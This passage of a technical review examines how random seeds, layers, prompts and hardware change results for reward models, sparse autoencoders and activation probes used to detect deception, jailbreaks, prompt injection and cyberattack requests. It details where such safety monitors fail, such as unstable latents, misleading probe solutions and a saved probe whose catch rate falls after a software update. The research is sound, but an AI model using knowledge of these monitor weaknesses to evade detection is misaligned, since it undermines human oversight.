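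|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Focus | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Safety | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of all six | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The overall score looks stable because averaging hides changes in individual categories. The Ties category, which tests how a model handles answers of similar quality, varies more than six times as much as the overall score. Two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 10 points on it. Changing the seed mattered far more here than system-level randomness, unlike in the team's DPO runs.

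Repeating one seed can also give a precise but misleading estimate. The repeated seed improved the Safety score by 54.6 points over the untrained starting model, with a standard deviation of 0.6, while the five different seeds improved it by 45.3 points on average. A developer who used only that seed would have overestimated the recipe's typical effect on safety by about nine points.

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of 2 points in the overall score as significant. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points per run, two equally good recipes would differ by at least that much about 20% of the time. In the main comparison, their selection methods DRTS and DeltaUCB improved the overall score by 31.2 and 33.9 points, against 27.8 for a single run with random pairs. Over five seeds, the two methods averaged 27.7 and 28.2, which almost eliminated their lead over that random run. The settings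 may also have differed, because the team tuned selection separately for DPO and for reward modelling. Choosing the pairs with the greatest uncertainty gained 29.7 points, which is too close to the result for random pairs to overturn Gleave and Irving's negative result.

Reward models with similar benchmark scores can still disagree about individual answers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that the variance of their scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14, with an average above 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of two points, and in the usual preference formula, an answer with a two-point lead has an 88% chance of being preferred. Constant offsets between the models did not explain the spread.

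A reward model with a higher benchmark score may not produce a better final model either. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), two reward models scored 68.7 and 60.0 on the benchmark, but the language models trained with them by PPO scored 59.8 and 59.5 on other tests. Some reward models built on a different base model, or trained on different prompts, scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but fell behind in PPO.

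### Values inherited from the base model

Changing a reward model's seed leaves the value biases of its base model largely intact. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the questions, models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "success", while models built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

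The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on identical data with identical hyperparameters. It was already present in the probabilities the pretrained models assigned to the words. It took about 100,000 preference pairs to bring Llama and Gemma close together, and even that many did not close the gap between Qwen and either of them. These training runs used fixed seeds, so they don't show how much the gap would vary between repetitions. But the difference had the same direction in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma instruction-tuned models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain it.

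The members of an ensemble that all start from Llama would probably share Llama's preference for agency, however many fine-tuning seeds the ensemble included. Even new pretraining seeds might not remove a preference that comes from the pretraining text. Combining reward models from different families could expose such preferences as disagreement between members, but a preference common to all the families would still go unnoticed.

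## Sparse autoencoders: features across seeds and tests against baselines

Christian and colleagues detected a reward model's preferences from its scores. Researchers also want to find preferences, or signs of deception, in a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model processes text. A single activation is hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that represents the activations with a few active units from a large dictionary. Researchers call these units latents, and many seem to correspond to a recognizable feature of the text, such as a percentage sign or the phrase "no longer".

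An SAE also starts training from random weights. If training a second SAE on the same model with a different seed produces different latents, a latent from the first may reflect the seed more than the model.

### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

The encoder turns a list of activations h into latent activations z, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc × h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec × z + b_dec

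Training sets the weights W and b, and the function σ sets most entries of z to zero. In one typical experiment on GPT-2, h has 768 numbers and z has 16,384, of which 64 are active at a time. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. The decoder adds this column to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's activation.

The original type of SAE minimizes this loss:

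‖h − ĥ‖² + α × Σ|z_i|

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on latent activations. Increasing the penalty's coefficient α leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. TopK SAEs need no penalty because they keep the k largest latent activations and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.

Different dictionaries can achieve the same loss. Suppose some of a model's activations are spread evenly around a circle. Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart can describe every point on the circle, with at most two active at once. Turning all three by 60 degrees gives a different dictionary with the same reconstruction error and sparsity, and the random starting weights determine which one training finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different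 Features*, attribute the differences between seeds to the loss's many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve.

In theory, the dictionary can be unique apart from the order and scale of its latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a proof of this that requires perfect reconstruction, exactly k active latents and data that cover enough combinations of latents. The proof uses k × C² examples, where C is the number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary. That is 940,800 examples for 16 latents with three active, and a number with more than 360 digits for 16,384 latents with 64 active.

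Far fewer examples can be enough in practice. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 examples from a known dictionary of 16 directions. The directions learned by TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. These TopK SAEs had the correct dictionary size and k, which nobody knows for a real language model.

### Matching latents from two runs

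The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires a way to match their latents. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table shows invented similarities between three latents from run A and three from run B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
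| A3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.05. With the common threshold of 0.7, two of the three latents are shared and A3 is an orphan. If each latent could instead take its nearest neighbour, A3 would also match B2, and all three would count as shared. On real SAEs, the two rules give similar results.

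Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees) is very unlikely to arise by chance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated one of two dictionaries at random, and no pair of latents reached the 0.7 threshold. They also checked whether matched latents respond to the same text. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

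### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose used a strict version of this test, counting a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. They trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the small language model Pythia 160M, changing only the starting weights, and found that 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

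Each additional SAE contained new latents. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and higher k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. TopK SAEs overlapped less than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

Many orphans were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted which passages activated it. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two latents was 0.10. A researcher with only the second SAE might never have found the latent for country names.

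The usual quality measures do not reveal this problem. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 and found that reconstruction and sparsity scores were similar across two seeds. But the latents of one kind, trained end to end, differed greatly between seeds. The loss for these SAEs compared the language model's output with and without the SAE inserted, instead of comparing the activations themselves. Apparently, many sets of latents can preserve the output through different computations in the later layers. Adding a loss term for the activations in those layers made the latents similar across seeds.

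Changing the seed in Braun's experiments also changed the training text. Paulo and Belrose gave every SAE the same text in the same order, as Lim and colleagues did, so their results measure only the effect of the starting weights. Lim and colleagues warn that a shared data order probably makes latents easier to match. If a second team trained an SAE on different text, the overlap could be lower than the published figures.

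### What the unstable latents do

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated a reappearance probability for each latent:

p = X ÷ N

N is the number of other SAEs (95 here), and X is the number of those that contain a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. A latent is stable if p is at least 0.95 and unstable if p is at most 0.05. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The average p was about 0.75, well above the 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia. Gerasimov's rule ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries were half as large, which may explain part of the difference.

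Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by switching off random sets of latents. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Switching off the unstable latents hardly changed the reconstruction and made GPT-2's predictions only slightly worse. Switching off the smaller set of stable latents did much more damage.

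Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mention spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". The word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively.

Unstable latents rarely recur individually, but as a group they cover much the same subspace (set of dimensions) in every run, so they are not just noise. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents also describe another SAE's unstable latents well. The subspace has an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so some overlap would occur by chance.

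Gerasimov and colleagues support this explanation with a synthetic test. They built a dictionary of 100 directions in 32 dimensions, drawing 80 freely and confining the other 20 to a single plane. They generated data by adding eight directions at a time and trained TopK SAEs with different seeds. The 80 free directions reappeared in nearly every run, while latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. The SAEs still recovered the shared plane much better than chance but, as in the circle example, each run divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues note that the test does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

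### Consistency as a criterion for choosing an SAE

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency across seeds alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They propose measuring it by the average similarity of the pairs in the best one-to-one assignment, which would be 0.68 in the small example above. TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M scored 0.80 on this measure. The average was 0.51 for the rarest latents, which were active at most about twice per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most common.

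In this study, TopK SAEs were more consistent than L1 SAEs, the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose found. The choice of settings may partly explain this. For each type, Song and colleagues searched over hyperparameters and kept the configuration with the highest consistency across three runs, so the types could differ in sparsity. Their L1 SAEs also had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency.

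Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, all with the same dictionary size. The table shows those with about 60 active latents. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
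| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. The ranking by stability is the reverse of the ranking by reconstruction, so a researcher who selects an SAE for its reconstruction will tend to pick a less stable one. L1 SAEs remain more stable than TopK SAEs when reconstruction is nearly equal, but they need more active latents. An L1 SAE with 91 active latents explains 85.6% of the variance and 76.4% of its latents are stable, compared with 86.2% and 61.9% for a TopK SAE with 32 active latents.

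Pooling several runs can avoid the trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE. It did slightly better on two standard tests of SAE quality and slightly worse on two others. This method requires training several SAEs instead of one, although a modest number was enough.

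Stability can also collapse when k is set too high. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds, and counted a latent as stable if it recurred in both other runs. The stable share was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Setting k to 256 hardly enforces sparsity, because that is half the number of activation dimensions. Most latents at that setting never became active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable.

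Lim and colleagues also tried to predict from a single run which latents are stable. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a random stable latent is ranked above a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Using six simple statistics gave an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 using only how often a latent is active. The best single predictor was how close a latent lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

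Whether this classifier worked on another model depended on a small implementation detail. It scored 0.41 on GPT-2, worse than guessing, when GPT-2's statistics were scaled using the averages and spreads from Pythia, but 0.77 when they were scaled using GPT-2's own. Fitting the classifier also requires several seeds at least once.

### AxBench: detecting and steering concepts

A latent that recurs across seeds may still be useless in practice, so researchers also compare SAEs with simpler methods on a task. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text and steer a model to write about it. They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer, and gave the supervised methods 144 generated training examples per concept.

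To steer with a latent, they added its decoder direction, multiplied by a strength, to the model's activations. A language model judge scored each output from 0 to 2 on concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low.

Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths for every concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the ten instructions, and reported its score on the other half. The table shows averages over the four layers.

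| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the activations. The difference in means is the average activation with a concept minus the average without it. Both methods detected concepts much better than the latents whose automatic descriptions named those concepts.

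Much of the gap in detection came from using descriptions to choose the latent. When Wu and colleagues chose it using the training examples instead, its AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But the SAE then lost its main advantage, that it needs no labelled data, and counting words did almost as well. For steering, choosing the latent with examples did not help. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions partly explain the SAEs' results, because automatic descriptions often focus on single words and miss broader concepts.

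AxBench used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so the benchmark cannot show how much the scores depend on the seed. Because the scores are averages over hundreds of concepts, another seed would probably change the results for individual concepts more than the overall gap.

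### Probing with strong baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions in which SAEs might help a probe. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and used activations from Gemma 2 9B. To build each SAE probe, they selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five methods trained directly on the activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. They tried up to ten hyperparameter settings for each method.

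The comparison simulates a practitioner who can choose among all these methods. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. Adding candidates can lower test scores because a method may score best on validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data.

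SAE probes did not help on average with few training examples or unbalanced classes either. When labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, the validation data were no longer reliable, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe generally did worse.

They used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which could favour the baselines, but they also selected the SAEs by their average score on the test data, which could favour the SAEs. Repeating the main experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and a different collection of SAEs makes it less likely that one dictionary or one seed explains the result.

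In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they were repeatedly misled by promising results for SAEs, which disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. For example, SAEs at first seemed good at revealing faulty datasets and detecting properties spread over several tokens, but improved baselines also did both.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a safety task. In the 2025 notes *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe testing whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in user prompts. The test prompts differed from the training data because they used new jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safety training. The team had expected a probe on a few interpretable latents to be less easily misled by accidental patterns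 in the training data, but ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and did better than the SAEs. The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

### SAEs trained on random models

An interpretable latent doesn't by itself show that the SAE has found something the model learned. A useful control is to train an SAE on a language model with random starting weights, which has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, which found that automatic descriptions of such an SAE's latents can still be plausible.

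Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control on GPT-2 with the same SAE settings as before. Descriptions of the random model's latents could again score highly, partly because even random weights pass on information about which words are in the text. Stability across seeds distinguished the trained model from the random one much better. The trained model had many stable latents over a wide range of matching thresholds, while almost none of the random model's latents recurred.

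However, agreement between runs is an imperfect sign that an SAE has found the true features. In another synthetic experiment by Song and colleagues, an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true directions. Its latents were close to the true directions, with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because several latents could represent the same direction. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, similarity was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. In a synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features.

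### Better selection of latents for steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions. They labelled latents with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For example, they gave a latent the tag "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They also removed latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

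For each pair, Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 steering strengths and used cross-validation so that no strength was scored on the instructions used to choose it. On several forums, the SAEs came close to AxBench's LoRA score, which was about 0.6 for the 9B model. AxBench's own SAE scores for that model were 0.19 and 0.14. The procedure, which they had tuned on one layer, also worked on a layer they had set aside, but prompting remained better.

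Part of the gain probably came from easier concepts. AxBench sampled its concepts at random from the list of descriptions, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the latents that best fitted a tag. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's. When they tested 100 randomly chosen latents with the original descriptions, they largely reproduced AxBench's low scores. They did not retrain LoRA on the new concepts.

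Jørgensen and Hansen also present choosing a separate strength for each latent as an improvement on AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that they had already chosen the strength separately for each concept. The new result therefore supports a narrower claim, that some latents steer well and can be found using labelled data. It does not show that an SAE will contain a good latent for every concept a developer wants to control.

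### What an auditor can infer from one dictionary

Paulo and Belrose quote an early hope that a complete list of a model's features could help establish that "a model will never lie". If an auditor searched an SAE's dictionary for latents related to deception and found none, that would be weak evidence that the model does not represent deception.

An SAE may lack a deception feature by chance. Suppose the feature appears in 30% of SAEs trained with different seeds. One SAE would miss it 70% of the time, five independent SAEs would all miss it 17% of the time, and ten would all miss it 3% of the time. The auditor would not know the true percentage for a feature nobody has found. It could be lower than 30%, because rare latents recur least reliably across seeds and deception may be rare in the SAE's training text.

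Training SAEs with more seeds would not help if they all miss the feature for the same reason. For example, the dictionary may be too small, or the concept may occupy several dimensions that no single latent captures. A latent's automatic description may also be too vague for the auditor to recognize it as the right one.

Finding a latent labelled "deception" is more informative, but the label needs testing. The auditor can check whether a similar latent appears in SAEs trained with other seeds and other text, and whether it responds to deceptive passages that weren't used to label it. Strengthening or suppressing the latent should also change the model's behaviour in the expected way. The auditor needs to retrain the SAE, which is the measuring instrument, but not the audited model, because the claim is about that one model.

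An auditor who has labelled examples of deception can start with a linear probe, which takes fewer resources than a sparse autoencoder. The probe's results can also vary from run to run, but the auditor can use held-out examples to measure how many cases it misses. Searching a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and finding nothing gives no such error rate.

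## Probes for deception and misuse: seeds, prompts, layers and hardware

Developers use probes as monitors because probes read activations the model has already computed, so they add little compute. A probe can flag a deceptive answer or a request for help with a cyberattack while the model is running. The seed affects some probes' results more than others, depending on the type of probe and the training method.

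### Why logistic regression barely depends on the seed

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, such as honest ones (0) and deceptive ones (1), runs the model on them and saves the activations at one layer. Averaging over the tokens gives one list of numbers, h, for each text. The probe then computes:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The list w has one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The result, p, is the predicted probability that the text is deceptive. Regularized logistic regression chooses w and b to minimize this loss, where y is the label:

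average of [−y × log p − (1 − y) × log(1 − p)] + (λ/2) × ‖w‖²

The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher then scores the probe on new texts, often by AUROC. A deployed monitor also needs a threshold for p above which it raises an alarm.

This loss is convex, and with a penalty (λ above zero) it has exactly one minimum, so an optimizer that runs to completion finds the same weights from any starting point. When a model has thousands of activations per layer and a researcher has only a few hundred texts, many directions separate the training texts perfectly. Without the penalty, increasing the weights along any of these directions would keep lowering the loss, and the result could depend on where training started and stopped.

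Chance can still enter through the data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) lists splitting the examples into training and test sets among the random steps in its experiments. A different split changes the loss, and therefore its minimum.

The probes in *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) were very stable across seeds. They use regularized logistic regression to detect when a model secretly encodes sensitive data, for instance by hiding it in an acrostic. The probe directions from different seeds had a cosine similarity above 0.998, an angle of less than four degrees. The paper used at most three seeds per model, but the training problem is convex, which is a reason to expect the same result with more seeds. Preprocessing mattered far more than the seed. The activations go through two normalization steps before they reach the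 probe, and omitting either one raised the false-positive rate from 0% to between 83% and 97%.

Attention probes lack the guarantee of a single minimum. They learn which tokens to focus on, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives their score in a compact form:

softmax(A × θ_q)ᵀ × A × θ_v

The matrix A has one row of activations for each token. The learned vector θ_q determines how much weight each token gets, and θ_v determines what each token contributes to the score. Larger versions add up the scores from several such units, called heads. Swapping two heads gives a different set of weights with the same loss, so the loss cannot have a single minimum. Some minima are worse than others, and the seed influences which one training reaches. The same applies to probes that contain a small neural network.

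### Contrast-consistent search

Methods that learn without labels can have an even less certain outcome. The best-known example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into two statements, one answering it with "yes" and the other with "no", and trained a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The loss for each pair was:

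(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, meaning probabilities that don't sum to 1, since exactly one of the two statements should be true. The second term penalizes the trivial solution of giving both statements a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

This formula has no term for truth, so a probe that gives 0.1 to every true statement and 0.9 to every false one has the same loss as one that does the reverse. Because the loss also has several minima, Burns and colleagues trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss. On average, CCS was 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly, and its accuracy varied about half as much between prompts.

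Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a low CCS loss is a poor guide to what a probe has learned. They proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some assignment of probabilities that tracks the property achieves the lowest possible loss. In one experiment, they added either "banana" or "shed" to the end of film review prompts. Among CCS runs that differed only in their initial weights, a substantial number sorted the prompts by the added word instead of the review's sentiment, while others did not. Rewording the prompt also changed accuracy on a test of common misconceptions.

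More random starts would not solve this problem, because the run with the lowest loss may be the one that learned to detect the added word. Labels help exclude such solutions only if the training texts separate truth from other properties. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann found that both CCS and an earlier supervised probe failed to generalize in basic ways. The supervised probe misclassified negated versions of statements from its own training data.

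### Instructions, layers and training facts

Newer deception probes use labels that come from the prompt. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) instructed the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and placed a simple factual statement after the instruction. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true.

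To find out which choices matter most, they trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of four choices and scored them on examples from three deception datasets. An analysis of variance then divided the variation in AUROC between the choices. For each choice, the share is:

share = Σ (mean score of the option − overall mean)² ÷ Σ (score of the probe − overall mean)²

Both sums run over all the probes. The table shows the shares, with the unexplained part for Llama calculated from the others.

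| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens to average over | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

Two models of different sizes and families agree, so the main result is unlikely to be an accident. The unexplained part includes effects of particular combinations, such as an instruction pair that works only with certain statements. The seed was not one of the four choices, but it probably matters little for these regularized logistic regressions.

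The shares of variance depend heavily on which options the researchers include. Suppose one pair of instructions gives AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.62 at two layers, and another gives 0.80 and 0.82. The instructions then explain 99% of the variance and the layer 1%. If the researchers add an early layer at which both probes score 0.50, the instructions explain only 27% and the layer 60%, although the scores at the first two layers have not changed. Natarajan and colleagues compared dozens of instruction pairs but only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma.

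The choice of layer can matter much more when a wider range of layers is compared. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. For Qwen3.5-9B, the AUROC on new attacks averaged 0.718 across all layers and reached 0.926 at the best one. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.948 and the best was 0.976, so how much the layer matters also varies between models.

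A factor can explain a large share of the variance and still offer only a small improvement. When Natarajan and colleagues used validation data to choose a single instruction pair, the average AUROC over ten datasets rose from 0.689 with the default pair to 0.721. They interpret the small effect of the factual statements as a sign that the probes detect an intention to deceive. But a probe that detected role-playing would produce a similar pattern, and the default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

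### One hundred seeds for Google's probes

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the team trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The loss weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The table shows the test loss for four of the probes.

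| Probe | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Rolling attention, 10 heads | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads, highest token score | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |

The seed hardly affected the linear probe, as its convex training loss would suggest, but the last probe's loss varied widely between seeds. Choosing the seed on validation data lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average across all probe types. Changing the probe type could lower it from 0.064 to below 0.03.

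The type of probe matters because some attacks sit inside very long prompts. If ten tokens score +5 and the other 9,990 score −1, a probe that averages over the whole prompt gives −0.99 and misses the attack. A rolling probe averages over short windows and takes the highest result, which would be +5. The linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks, while the ten-head rolling attention probe that Google selected missed 3%.

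Kramár and colleagues also compared probes on public datasets, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. Choosing the best seed raised the AUROC by 0.011 on average, while the best type of probe scored 0.109 higher than the linear probe when both used their median seed. These figures suggest that the type of probe matters about ten times as much as the seed. However, the team chose the best seeds by their test scores, so a developer could expect to gain less than 0.011. The linear probe was also badly tuned, because its training settings were meant for probes with at least ten times as many parameters.

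An earlier logistic regression by Kantamneni's team shows how much the tuning mattered. Its median AUROC across the datasets was 0.944, compared with 0.814 for Google's linear probe. The best new probes beat the logistic regression by only about 0.03. Google's linear probe also gained more from choosing the best seed (0.014) than any other probe type. With a convex loss, the seed should matter little once training reaches the minimum, so training probably stopped too early.

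Dong and colleagues found that training settings had a similar effect. With their lowest learning rate, the average AUROC of their linear probes stayed between 0.967 and 0.970 across batch sizes. With a learning rate 30 times as high, it ranged from 0.919 to 0.964. More complex probes did worse in their experiments, perhaps because they read a single token near the start of the model's answer and so didn't have to find the signal in a long text.

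### The same probe on different hardware

A trained probe's verdict on the same request can also change with the number format or batch size (the number of prompts processed together), because these affect rounding. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this with 768 probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified the sentiment of film reviews or detected spam. Khatri trained each probe under one configuration and compared its verdicts on the same examples under others. The models always chose the most likely next token. The table shows how many verdicts changed.

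| Position the probe reads | All examples | Same text in both runs | Different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.08% | none |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the end of the prompt, the text is the same in both runs, and rounding almost never changes the probe's verdict. During generation, rounding can change the text itself. With BF16, changing only the batch size changed the tokens in 25% of examples by the 20th position. With 32-bit arithmetic, it changed no tokens and none of 201,960 verdicts.

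Most of these changes in verdict don't show up in accuracy, which changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points at the 20th token because verdicts that became wrong roughly balanced those that became right. AUROC also barely changed. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example. Developers can also use software that gives the same result for every batch size, or process the finished answer again in a fixed way before applying the probe.

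The probes in this study had the easy task of classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive to hardware, since they face harder cases and must keep false alarms rare. If a sentiment probe gives conflicting verdicts on the same review, at least one must be wrong, because the review's sentiment doesn't depend on what the model writes after it. A deception monitor's verdict, however, should change if the model answers honestly in one run and deceptively in the other. Khatri trained each probe with only one seed, so the study cannot compare the effect of hardware with that of retraining.

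Software updates can cause larger changes. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test of saved probes meant to stop a model during an attack. Under newer software, results for five of the seven models stayed within 2 percentage points of the originals. For Mistral 7B, however, the saved probe stopped 12% of 40 attacks, down from 82%. Retraining restored the rate to 80%, but the new probe used layer 1 instead of layer 11. Judging by Khatri's results for fixed text, rounding alone is unlikely to explain such a drop, so developers should retest saved probes after every update.

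### Choosing a layer, prompt or seed on the test data

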